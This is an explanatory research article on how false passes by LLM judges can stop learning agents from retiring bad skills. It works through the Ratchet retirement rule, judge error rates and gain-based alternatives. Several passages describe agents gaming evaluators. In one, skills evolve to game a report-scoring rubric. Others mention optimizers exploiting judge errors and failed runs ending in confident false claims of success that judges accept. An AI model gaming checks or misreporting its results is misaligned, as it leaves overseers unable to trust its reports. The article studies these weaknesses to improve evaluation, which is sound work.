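# How evaluator bias can silently disable corrective mechanisms in learning agents

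## What does it mean for an evaluator to switch off self-correction?

A learning agent is an AI system that changes how it acts based on how its earlier attempts went. Many current agents run on a large language model (LLM) whose weights stay fixed. They learn by writing short pieces of guidance for themselves and reading the relevant piece before the next task. Such an agent also needs ways to correct its mistakes, such as deleting bad guidance, repeating failed work, or going back to an earlier version. Each correction starts when an evaluator judges that something failed. If the evaluator regularly passes failed work, the corrections stop, even though every part of the correction mechanism still runs.

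Suppose an agent writes market reports, and a second language model, the judge, passes or fails each one. The agent records how the reports written with each piece of guidance fared, and it drops guidance whose reports keep failing. One piece of guidance requires a precise figure for every claim, so the agent invents figures where it has no data. A judge that checks the figures against the data fails those reports, and the agent eventually drops the guidance. But a judge that treats precise figures as a sign of careful work passes them, so the agent keeps the guidance and continues to invent figures.

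In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a report-writing agent. They found that a judge that marks failures as passes can stop the removal of bad guidance altogether once its bias exceeds a threshold.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from an existing benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files let through 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. An LLM accepted about three times as many of them as a stricter mechanical checker given the same evidence, but the mechanical checker's strictness also meant that it certified only about a quarter of all claims.

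### Terms and the confusion table

An evaluator is anything that produces the verdicts a learning agent acts on. It can be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), a person, or an LLM judge (a language model used as an evaluator). A deterministic grader is an evaluator that applies a fixed mechanical check, such as running unit tests on a program. A corrective mechanism is any part of the learning loop that removes, reverses or repairs something after reported failures.

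The main corrective mechanism discussed here is the removal of skills. A skill is a stored piece of guidance or code that the agent retrieves for later tasks. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, built two months before the report-writing study, in which each skill is a short structured file that lists when it applies, its key insight, common pitfalls and what to verify before answering. Retirement means taking a skill out of use because its recorded results are poor. Cap eviction means removing the lowest-ranked skill because the library is full, however good that skill is.

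Four rates describe what the evaluator does to a skill's record. The true pass rate *p* is the share of attempts that really succeed, and the observed pass rate *q* is the share that the evaluator reports as successes. The false-pass rate α is the share of true failures that the evaluator reports as passes. The false-fail rate β is the share of true passes that it reports as failures. Observed passes come partly from good work that the evaluator recognises and partly from bad work that it lets through:

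*q* = (1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*)

Suppose the agent writes 100 reports with the figure-inventing skill, 30 of them good and 70 bad, and suppose the judge has α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Judge reports a pass | Judge reports a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is good | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Report is bad | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The agent sees only the bottom row. The skill's true pass rate is 0.30, but its observed pass rate is 0.69, so it looks useful even though it usually fails.

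Under the same judge, a good skill with *p* = 0.8 would have *q* = 0.84. It still ranks above the bad skill, but the gap between them has shrunk from 50 points to 15. A rule that compares skills with one another could still pick out the worse one if the judge's error rates are the same for both. But a rule that removes only skills that fail more often than they succeed would find nothing to remove.

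### Random error and systematic error

All evaluators make mistakes, and most of the mistakes don't disable anything. The ones that matter lean in one direction.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both sorts of error. They tested 27 vision-language models as judges of 1,019 recorded runs in which agents operated a computer or phone, and compared the verdicts with careful human labels. When they had a judge reassess the same run with some randomness in its sampling, 6–9% of the verdicts flipped, but overall accuracy stayed stable. This random error can spoil a single verdict, but it mostly cancels over many.

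Collecting more verdicts does not reduce systematic error. In the example above, the random error in the observed pass rate (one standard error) is about 5 percentage points after 100 reports and about half a point after 10,000. The estimate gets more precise, but it converges on 0.69 when the true value is 0.30.

Symmetric noise, in which α and β are equal, is an intermediate case. With both rates at 0.2, the bad skill would show 38 passes in 100 instead of the true 30, but enough data would still show that it fails more often than it succeeds. False-pass bias, in which failures pass more often than successes fail, can make a bad skill appear to succeed more often than it fails. *The Blind Curator* compared the two by deliberately corrupting correct verdicts. Symmetric noise left retirement intact, while false-pass bias past a certain threshold disabled it, however much data was collected.

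Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the computer-use test, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also attributes the failure of its juries to votes that were not independent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that even judges with high scores on standard agreement measures can lead to badly inflated rates of false findings.

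### A correction that never fires

A corrective mechanism can work badly without being disabled. In the *Ratchet* experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the agent retire a skill after 20 trials instead of 100 and on weaker evidence. The agent's usual gain of about 33 percentage points on held-out coding problems disappeared. It was retiring skills too easily, probably ones that had merely been unlucky. An operator could see the problem in the test score and check the log of removals.

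If the agent never retires a skill, its removal log stays empty. A library of good skills would also produce an empty log, so the lack of removals looks like a sign that the skills are good.

"Silent" here means invisible in the aggregate measures an operator watches, such as the average pass rate or the overall quality of the output. The judge's own scores hide the problem because a lenient judge raises them. *The Blind Curator* reports that even quality on evaluation tasks held steady in its experiments, except where the false passes also left the agent with too few of the failures from which it writes new skills. In the steady cases, the agent lost its means of removing a bad skill before any visible loss of quality. How much this matters depends on whether the agent later picks up a skill that does real harm.

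### Why developers use LLM judges anyway

If a deterministic grader with almost no false passes is available, using it is the simplest option, but often there isn't one. Tasks with no answer key or mechanical check are called reference-free. Report writing is a standard example, because no unit test establishes that a market analysis is sound.

A judge that is given the correct answer only needs to compare the agent's response with it. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) points out that this is how judging works in SealQA, a question-answering benchmark common in research on skill-learning agents. On a reference-free task, a judge inside a learning loop has no such answer and must decide for itself what counts as correct. The paper argues that the judge's ability to evaluate answers is therefore bounded by its ability to solve the task. If that's right, false passes should concentrate on the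 tasks where the agent most needs correcting, at least when agent and judge are similar models.

Hand-written verifiers and human labels are also hard to scale. Verifiers for computer-use agents cover only a small set of curated tasks, and they can't check an old recording when the environment it came from no longer exists. Human labels are slow to produce. The 1,019 runs in *OSReward* took roughly 800 hours of human work, and training an agent can require millions of verdicts.

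### The judge biases that matter here

Researchers have identified a dozen or more biases in LLM judges. Many affect comparisons between two answers, such as a preference for whichever comes first, and have no direct counterpart when a judge passes or fails one report at a time. The biases relevant to self-correction are those that raise α.

The simplest evaluator bias is leniency, a tendency to accept work regardless of its quality. Sun and colleagues report the share of true failures each judge caught and the share of true successes it accepted. Subtracting these from 100% gives α and β, respectively. The last column covers a harder subset, mostly runs on which the human annotators initially disagreed.

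| Judge | Accuracy | α | β | α on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 12.1% | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 have nearly the same accuracy, but Sonnet wrongly accepts about 20% of failures and GPT-5 about 12%. An operator could not tell from accuracy alone which of them is safer to put in charge of retirement. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one. The test set had more failures than successes (57% to 43%), which gave judges more chances to wrongly accept a run, but that imbalance is too small to explain the ratio.

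The verdicts depended heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions flipped 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots flipped 5–7%. The typical false pass is therefore a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. Text-only judges show a similar bias toward acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted.

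Not every evaluator is lenient, though. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an LLM judge to review citations that an automatic verifier had flagged as fabricated or unverifiable. The whole pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations in a hand-labelled sample, and the judge's typical mistake was to call a real citation fabricated. The worst false passes came from the verifier. Of 20 citations it had accepted, which the judge therefore never saw, only 12 held up. So α has to be measured for each evaluator and kind of failure, and can't be inferred from whether the evaluator is a language model.

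Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Better judges have less length bias, but they still have some.

Authority bias is undue trust in signs of expertise or official backing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect program. They then added a note saying that the first program followed a standard expert handbook, without changing the code. When the first program was incorrect, the note cut Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy on code generation from 44% to 24%. This small model already favoured whichever program came first, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger judges. In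 reports, the closest equivalent to such a note is a bibliography. Earlier work reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references sway both LLM and human judges.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a closely related model wrote. This is a concern for self-improving agents because developers often give one model several roles in the loop. The evidence is mixed on how easily self-preference can be triggered. Earlier studies found that models prefer their own outputs, but when Zhao and colleagues only labelled a program as the product of the judge's own model family, each judge's accuracy on code generation changed by less than three points. The preference may depend on resemblance in style rather than on the label.

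### How this differs from reward hacking

The better-known way for a bad evaluator to spoil learning is reward hacking, in which the agent learns to produce outputs that score well without doing the task. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in report writing, where skills evolved to game the scoring rubric until an independent judge caught the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) locates the danger in the search process, since an optimizer that runs for thousands of iterations will find the cases where the evaluator "is wrong and build on them".

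An evaluator can disable correction even if the agent never learns to fool it. The agent can keep writing its reports the same way, and a bad skill will survive because the judge passes too many of its failures. *The Blind Curator* introduced errors into a deterministic grader's verdicts, so the false passes did not depend on the agent having learned to fool a judge, and skill retirement still stopped.

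The two faults can occur together. A skill that tells the agent to close every report with a confident summary may earn extra passes from a lenient judge, and selecting skills by their records then starts to favour whatever the judge rewards. By that point the difference between the faults is partly a matter of definition, but it still matters for diagnosis. An operator who searches the agent's transcripts for cheating may find none, because the error is in the verdicts.

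## How does an agent remove bad skills when its grader is right?

The *Ratchet* agent writes short Python programs, and unit tests pass or fail them. Wrong verdicts should be rare, so the agent shows what removing skills can do when the evidence is sound. In *Library Drift* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe the same agent and the problem that removal should solve. An agent that only adds skills ends up with many stale or nearly identical ones, so it retrieves the wrong guidance more often, and its results stagnate or even fall below what it would achieve with no skills. As evidence, they cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills written by people raised success by 16.2 percentage points and skills written by language models did not raise it.

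### One round of Ratchet

One language model with fixed weights, Claude Opus 4.7, fills every role in the loop except that of grader. Zhang and colleagues divide each round into five phases:

1. Evaluation: the agent attempts a held-out set of tasks that serves to measure progress. For each task a router picks one active skill or none, a solver writes the program, and the unit tests pass or fail it.
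2. Training pass: the agent does the same on a separate set of training tasks. A log records the task, the skill and the outcome of every attempt.
3. Critic: the model reviews failed training attempts. It labels the skill's effect as helped, hurt, neutral or inapplicable, and it names the kind of failure in a few words.
4. Synthesis: the model groups the failures of the last six rounds by kind. If at least three failures share a kind that no active skill covers, it writes a new skill on how to avoid them. It adds at most two skills per round and follows a fixed guide on how to write them.
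5. Curator: a final step computes a score for each skill and takes the worst ones out of use.

The agent also rolls back to the library from its best round if the held-out score stays more than ten points below its best value for five rounds in a row. Rollback and synthesis use the same verdicts as the curator, so a wrong judge can disturb them too.

### The retirement rule

The curator scores each skill from its record:

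score = (successes − failures) / trials

The agent retires a skill that has at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. A skill with 45 passes and 55 failures scores exactly −0.10, so the cutoff is a pass rate of 45%. The curator hides the retired skill from the router but keeps its record, so the agent could reinstate it later.

The agent can also remove skills through cap eviction, which uses the same score and starts once the library holds 50 active skills. The 100-trial minimum applies only to retirement, so eviction can remove a skill before it reaches 100 trials. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises hard caps because they remove the lowest-ranked skill even when there is little evidence against it, which brings back the hasty removals that a minimum number of trials should prevent.

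The critic's labels don't seem to affect a skill's score. Zhang and colleagues compute the score from the logged outcomes of attempts in which the agent used the skill. They use the labels as raw material for new skills and as an early warning for the operator. A failure that the critic considers unrelated to the skill therefore counts against it as much as any other. A curator could use the "hurt" label, which is a judgement about whether the skill caused the failure, to exclude unrelated failures from the score.

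### The coding experiment

The first version of the *Ratchet* paper, from May 2026, tests the loop on MBPP+, a set of 378 short programming tasks with extra unit tests to catch programs that pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues had the model attempt every task five times without skills and discarded the roughly 273 tasks it solved every time. They drew 100 of the remaining tasks to form "hard-100", with 60 for training and 40 for evaluation. The solver gets one attempt at each task and can't run its code. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and they repeated every condition three times.

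The agent solved 25.8% of the held-out tasks at the start and averaged 58.4% over the last ten rounds. In the control condition, the loop still wrote skills, but the router never gave any to the solver, and success stayed flat. The table shows the gain in each condition, which is the average over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

| Condition | Gain in points | Active skills at the end |
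|---|---|---|
| Default | +32.8 | 50 |
| Skills written but never supplied | +0.2 | 42 |
| Similarity search picks the skill | +7.7 | 42 |
| No guide for writing skills | +18.7 | 50 |
| Cap of 100 skills | +31.7 | 100 |
| Hasty retirement | −1.9 | 2 |

The hasty rule retired a skill after 20 trials if it had failed at least as often as it had succeeded, and this eliminated the usual gain. The library shrank to two skills, and the router supplied a skill on only 19% of held-out tasks. The result fell below the no-skill control, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining skills did harm. But the drop was less than one task in forty, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

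Zhang and colleagues consider retirement one of the agent's essential parts, but none of their eight variations turns it off. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain an agent would lose if it relied on the cap alone.

It is also unclear how often the retirement rule acted. Zhang and colleagues report 89 retired skills in the default condition. If all of them had met the 100-trial minimum, they would have needed at least 8,900 trials in total. A run has 10,000 attempts, and the router supplied a skill on about 73% of held-out tasks. If training tasks were similar, only about 7,300 attempts used a skill, so some of the 89 must have been removed another way, most likely through cap eviction. Zhang and colleagues also report 15 retired skills in the control condition, although no skill there had a single trial and the library never filled up.

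Judging by the same figures, the rule seems to act late. With 73 skill uses per round spread over 50 skills, an average skill takes almost 70 of the 100 rounds to collect 100 trials. Popular skills reach that number sooner, and some other skills never reach it.

A second experiment used the coding agent Claude Code to solve 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Average success rose from 65% without skills to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. This provides little evidence about removal, because at two new skills per round the library could not reach its cap of 50. Peak scores can also overstate improvement. In the MBPP+ control, where no skill was ever in use, the peak was still nine points above the starting value.

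### A guarantee against getting worse

Besides the experiments, *Ratchet* offers a mathematical argument that the loop cannot do much worse than an agent without skills. The paper calls this non-divergence. Let *p*₀ be the chance of solving a task without a skill and *p* the chance with a given skill. The skill's contribution is the average of *p* − *p*₀ over tasks. The proposition is that

expected pass rate ≥ average *p*₀ − (τ + ε) − *C*δ

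Here τ is the retirement threshold (0.10) and *C* is the cap (50). The proof allows each skill's score to differ from its true contribution by up to ε, and δ is the chance that it differs by more.

A skill that survives its 100 trials has a score above −0.10. If that score is within ε of its true value, the skill lowers the success rate by at most 0.10 + ε on average. The chance that at least one of 50 scores is off by more than ε is at most 50δ, and even if the agent then failed every task, the average success rate would fall by at most another 50δ. When the router picks no skill, the agent performs as it would without a library.

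Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, then gives an ε of about 0.20 after 100 trials. The total margin is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35, which they describe as loose. Their main experiment starts with a pass rate of 0.258, so the floor is about −0.09, which guarantees nothing because a pass rate can't be negative. On the SWE-bench tasks the floor would be 0.30.

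The correct margin is even wider, at 0.54. The paper's formula for ε applies to outcomes between 0 and 1, but each trial adds either +1 or −1 to the score, which doubles the range and therefore doubles ε to about 0.39. The proof also leaves out skills with fewer than 100 trials. The agent already uses these skills, and at the average rate of use they stay below 100 trials for most of a run.

Looser numbers would not matter much if the argument were sound, because more trials would shrink ε. The bigger problem is its assumption that the score is an unbiased estimate of the skill's contribution. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang and colleagues trace the guarantee's weakness to LLM judges, which don't provide the unbiased reward it needs, but the assumption fails even when every verdict is correct.

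### Success with a skill is not improvement from it

The score depends only on how often the agent succeeds with the skill. If that happens with probability *p*, the expected score is 2*p* − 1, whereas the skill's contribution is *p* − *p*₀. The two are equal only when *p* = 1 − *p*₀, and there is no reason why a skill should satisfy that. These examples assume a perfect grader and unlimited trials:

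| Success without the skill | Success with it | True contribution | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.20 | Retire |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | +0.20 | Keep |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.50 | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 | Retire |

The agent loses the useful skill in the top row and keeps the seriously damaging one in the next row. With unlimited trials, the proposition would limit the loss from any surviving skill to 10 points, but here a surviving skill causes a loss of 30. More trials don't help, because they only make the agent more confident in the wrong number.

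The rule's typical mistake depends on how hard the tasks are. On hard-100, the agent solves about a quarter of the tasks unaided, so a skill with a pass rate above 45% is probably an improvement, and the typical mistake is to remove skills that help a little. On easy tasks, where the agent already does well unaided, almost any skill has a pass rate above 45%, so the rule keeps harmful ones.

The router makes the record still harder to interpret. If it tends to pick a certain skill for difficult tasks, that skill will collect failures it didn't cause. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that retirement "measures correlation, not causation".

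The gap between score and contribution also suggests another explanation for the hasty-retirement result, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to bad luck over so few trials. On tasks with a starting pass rate of about 0.3, a skill that raises success to 0.45 is a clear improvement, but it would still fail the hasty rule at its first check about three times in four. The threshold causes these failures, not bad luck, because a skill must solve more than half its tasks to pass, and the starting rate is far below that. The default threshold of 45% is hardly more lenient, but most skills are checked against it late in the run, if at all. Since the hasty condition changed both the number of trials and the threshold, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

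### Comparing runs with and without the skill

The obvious fix is to attempt tasks with and without a skill and judge the skill by the difference, called its gain. *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that also update their weights. Its method retires a skill when the measured gain falls below a threshold, and the paper proves a limit on how much each removal can reduce performance. The proof accounts for earlier removals. If two skills do the same job, dropping one makes the other more valuable, and the rule then protects it. Other systems still judge skills mainly by success alone. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) estimates a skill's reliability as (passes + 1) / (trials + 2), though it can also archive a skill after a user rejects it or when the policy behind it shows a negative gain.

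Gain also can't establish that a model no longer needs a skill, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Gain*. They consider public hubs, which hold up to about 100,000 skills and serve many different models. The goal is to retire a skill for a particular model once that model can manage without it. Such a skill has a gain of about zero because the model succeeds with or without it, but gain is also zero when the model fails with or without the skill. Wang and colleagues call skills in the first case "internalized" and those in the second "uncovered".

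The proof applies to any measure that equals zero whenever the two success rates are equal. Such a measure gives the same value to an uncovered skill, with rates of 0% and 0%, as to a mastered one, with rates of 100% and 100%. A rule that uses only this measure must treat both alike, so it either wrongly retires the uncovered skill or wrongly keeps the mastered one. The result covers the plain difference, the logarithm of the ratio and, for tasks that involve a single skill, the usual methods of dividing credit among contributors. Repeating the runs removes the noise but does not fix this error.

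To find out how often this happens, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a test task for each skill, then ran the model Qwen3.6-27B on the task three times with the skill and three times without. They kept 844 skills that had each helped at least one other model on its task. A judge scored each run on the points that required knowledge from the skill. The researchers then applied a published rule that retires a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. The rule removed 42 of the 73 uncovered skills, or 57.5%. For three other models, the share was 59–65%.

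An alternative rule retires a skill when the model scores at least 0.8 without it. This rule removed no uncovered skills, but only because a skill counts as uncovered when the model scores below 0.4 without it. A fairer comparison takes the verdict from one task and the skill's true state from another. In that test, the gain rule removed 45% of the uncovered skills and the alternative removed 14%, on only 29 decisions. The proof holds for any grader, but these percentages are estimates because the grader was imperfect. The judge was Qwen3.6-27B itself, though a different judge gave the same retirement verdict on 91% of the runs it rescored.

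The few skills that did harm are the most informative cases for studying how an agent removes bad skills. The table shows how many skills of each type the rules retired. It leaves out 295 skills with intermediate scores.

| Rule for retirement | Harmful (7) | Useful (198) | Mastered (271) | Uncovered (73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain below zero | 7 | 0 | 29 | 9 |
| Gain within 0.10 of zero | 0 | 0 | 166 | 42 |
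| Gain within 0.10 of zero and score with the skill at least 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 166 | 0 |
| Score without the skill at least 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 209 | 0 |

The rule that retires skills with a gain near zero removes those that make little difference, but it kept all seven harmful skills because their losses were far from zero. Retiring skills with a negative gain removed all seven. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern follows from how the rules work.

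Wang and colleagues did not test *Ratchet*'s rule, because it relies on evidence that builds up while the library is in use. The rule's 45% threshold can be applied to their definitions, but only roughly, since their scores measure partial success. It would retire all the harmful and uncovered skills in the table and keep all the useful and mastered ones. The rule's typical mistakes, such as keeping the skill that lowers success from 0.90 to 0.60, fall among the 295 intermediate skills.

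They also found that a skill's measured score depends more on the choice of task than on chance variation between runs. With three runs per skill, using three different tasks misclassified 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. The agent in *Ratchet* attempts the same 100 tasks in every round, so a skill's 100 trials may be repeated attempts at a handful of tasks. They would then carry less information than 100 trials on different tasks.

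So far, these errors have not measurably reduced performance. For each rule, Wang and colleagues deleted the skills it would retire and reran the 81 tasks in SkillsBench. The gain rule, scored on complete passes only, retired 31 skills. For 28 of them, no run had fully passed the test task with or without the skill, even though the skill raised partial scores. The rule based on unaided success retired 18. Neither set of deletions detectably changed the average reward, and the difference between the rules was 0.8 points in favour of the unaided rule (95% interval −1.7 to 3.1). Deleting every skill lowered the average reward by 19.1 points, so the benchmark is sensitive to the loss of skills that matter.

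A difference of up to three points could have gone unnoticed. But there is also good reason to expect the difference to be small, since an uncovered skill is doing little for the model when it is removed. The harm comes later, if the hub has recorded the skill as mastered and nobody repairs it. An agent that manages its own library may be right to drop such a skill, as long as it doesn't conclude that it has learned the task.

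The case for comparing runs is stronger when the judge is unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite Kevin and colleagues' argument that absolute scores mix a skill's quality with the judge's leniency, whereas the difference between two scores cancels much of that leniency. *Ratchet* doesn't compare runs, so nothing in its score offsets a lenient judge.

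## How much judge bias does it take to stop the removal of bad skills?

In the long run, the *Ratchet* agent retires a skill only if its observed pass rate *q* is at most 0.45. If a skill's true pass rate is below 0.45, a biased judge can still prevent its retirement by raising *q* above that threshold.

The size of the lift depends on the skill's true pass rate *p* and on the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates, α and β:

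*q* = (1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*)

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two error rates to describe automated verifiers in reinforcement learning.

### The limit for a single skill

Suppose the judge never fails good work, so that β is zero. The condition *q* ≤ 0.45 then becomes a limit on the false-pass rate:

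α* = (0.45 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If α is above α*, the agent keeps the skill. The table shows the limits for 100 attempts, where the agent retires the skill only if the judge passes at most 45. These limits are calculated from the published rule, not measured in experiments.

| Real successes | Real failures | False passes needed to reach 45 | Limit α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 75 | 20 | 0.27 |
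| 40 | 60 | 5 | 0.08 |

The agent keeps a skill that never works only if the judge passes almost half of its failures, but it keeps a skill that succeeds 40% of the time if the judge passes just over one failure in twelve. As a judge becomes more lenient, the agent therefore stops removing mildly bad skills long before it stops removing useless ones.

False fails work in the other direction. With β = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.27 to 0.30 for the skill with *p* = 0.25, and from 0.08 to 0.15 for the skill with *p* = 0.40. They make no difference to a skill that never succeeds. Once α exceeds 0.45, retirement stops for every skill, because false passes alone keep even a useless one above the cutoff. (This assumes that α + β is below 1, which holds for any judge that passes good work more often than bad.)

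Keeping a skill that the rule would have retired is sometimes better than removing it. On the hard coding tasks in the *Ratchet* experiment, the agent solved about 26% without help, so a skill with *p* = 0.40 is an improvement, and a lenient judge would stop the rule from wrongly removing it. Skills with *p* below 0.26 are harmful on those tasks. A judge with β = 0 needs a false-pass rate above about 0.26 to stop the rule from removing even the least harmful of them.

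### Why more trials don't help

More trials reduce the random error in the observed pass rate, but they can't correct the judge's bias.

The table shows the chance that a skill with *p* = 0.25 meets the retirement condition at a single check, assuming β is zero and the trials are independent. The limit for this skill is 0.27.

| α | Observed pass rate in the long run | 100 trials | 400 trials | 1,000 trials |
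|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.475 | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.40 | 0.550 | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

More trials make the correct decision more likely if α is below the limit, but if α is above it, they remove the agent's remaining chance of retiring the skill by luck. After 1,000 trials at α = 0.40, a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 0.52 to 0.58. An operator who trusted the judge would conclude that the skill succeeds more often than it fails, although it fails three times in four.

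With only 100 trials, the change from retiring to keeping is gradual, and it becomes sharp only as the records grow long. *Ratchet*'s curator also repeats the check every round, so a skill slightly above the limit has several chances to dip below the cutoff.

### Symmetric noise

If the judge makes both errors at the same rate *e*, false fails cancel part of the effect of false passes. The observed pass rate is *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*), and the limit becomes

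*e** = (0.45 − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

| True pass rate | Limit with false passes only | Limit with symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

These limits are also calculated from the published rule. Symmetric noise is less harmful because, as long as *e* is below 0.5, it pulls every pass rate towards 50% but never past it. A skill that fails more often than it succeeds will still appear to do so. If the cutoff were exactly 50%, symmetric noise with *e* below 0.5 could not protect a bad skill in the long run.

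*Ratchet*'s cutoff is 45%, however, so noise can move a skill's observed pass rate into the gap between 45% and 50%. A skill with *p* = 0.40 and *e* = 0.3 has an observed pass rate of 0.46, so the agent keeps it.

Even when symmetric noise doesn't stop retirement, it slows it. For a skill with *p* = 0.25, noise of 0.3 raises the observed pass rate to 0.40. This shrinks the distance to the cutoff from 20 percentage points to 5, so the agent needs about twenty times as many trials to reach the same confidence, which is more than most skills in a *Ratchet* run get.

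### The error rates of real judges

For a judge with known error rates, the same formula gives the highest true pass rate at which the agent would still retire a skill:

(0.45 − α) / (1 − α − β)

With a perfect judge, a skill is removed if its true success rate is below 45%. That threshold falls to 33% if the judge passes 20% of failed attempts and fails 5% of successful ones (α = 0.20, β = 0.05). It rises to 47% if the judge passes 10% of failed attempts and fails 15% of successful ones (α = 0.10, β = 0.15). Both judges would be 87.5% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad attempts, yet a skill that succeeds 40% of the time would be kept with the first judge and removed with the second.

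Sun and colleagues found both tendencies among judges of computer-use agents. A large group accepted almost everything, including failures, while a smaller, stricter group that included GPT-5.2 caught more failures but also rejected more good work. The pattern was stronger on the harder runs.

Judges inside skill-learning agents can be strict too. *EvoSpatial* (2026) describes an agent that builds up skills and tools for spatial reasoning, and compares its judge, Gemma4-31B, with human judgments. The judge agreed with people on 84% of skill cases and accepted 9% of skill applications that the evidence didn't support. If both figures come from the same cases, the judge must have rejected more than 16% of the sound applications, because it disagreed with people on 16% of all cases but only 9% of the unsupported ones. A judge with those error rates would make *Ratchet*'s rule slightly too harsh.

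A judge can have a high α, the share of failures that it passes, even when few of its passes are false. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 99 of their judge's marks on rubric items near the retirement threshold. It found that 9% of the full marks it could check were unsupported and that 2 of 20 zero marks were wrong. If it could check nearly all of the other 79 marks, about 7 of them were false passes, compared with 18 failures that the judge had caught. α would then be roughly 7 in 25, or 28%, and about 40% if partly met criteria count as failures. The sample is small, another language model did the regrading, and items near the threshold may be unusually hard to grade. But a judge that is right about 91% of its passes could still be lenient enough to prevent the removal of a skill with a true pass rate of 25%.

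### Rules with a different cutoff

Any rule that retires skills below a fixed pass rate *c* has the limit (*c* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) when β is zero. For a skill that never works, the limit is *c*. A rule with a lower cutoff therefore takes less bias to disable, even though it seems more cautious because it removes only the worst skills.

*SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a mentor model to invent tasks that expose another agent's weaknesses and to write skills that repair them. The system deletes a skill when fewer than 5% of the attempts that retrieved it succeed. In the long run, a false-pass rate above 5% would keep a skill that always fails from being deleted. The 9% rate of *EvoSpatial*'s judge would be high enough to do this, although it would hardly affect *Ratchet*'s rule.

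This calculation applies only if a fallible judge decides what counts as success. The success signal most likely comes from the strong model that scores attempts at the mentor's tasks, which Bao and colleagues describe as an LLM judge during training. They define the deletion rule in terms of "successful task completion", which a mechanical check could in principle determine, but the mentor invents its tasks in an environment that supplies no objectives or rewards.

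The smoothed success rate in *From Memory to Skills* has the same weakness, because it approaches α as trials accumulate for a skill that always fails. The system gets feedback either from a verifier or from a user's written comments, which it converts into a score. A user who doesn't notice an invented figure has the same effect as a lenient judge, while a user who explicitly rejects the result lowers the skill's reliability.

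### Comparing runs with and without the skill

Wang and colleagues list seven published retirement rules. Two, including the rule in *Ratchet*, use only the results obtained with the skill. Four use the gain, and one leaves the decision to a trained model.

Rules based on gain resist a lenient judge better. If the judge has the same error rates in both sets of runs, the false passes common to both cancel, and

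observed gain = (1 − α − β) × true gain

The measured gain has the correct sign as long as α + β is below 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, a skill that lowers success by 20 points appears to lower it by 10. A rule that retires skills with a negative measured gain will still remove it, although reaching the same level of confidence takes about four times as many runs.

The shrinkage does matter when the threshold isn't zero. One rule in Wang and colleagues' list retires a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. With the same judge, a useful skill with a true gain of 0.15 appears to gain only 0.075, so the rule retires it. Here the bias causes too many removals instead of too few.

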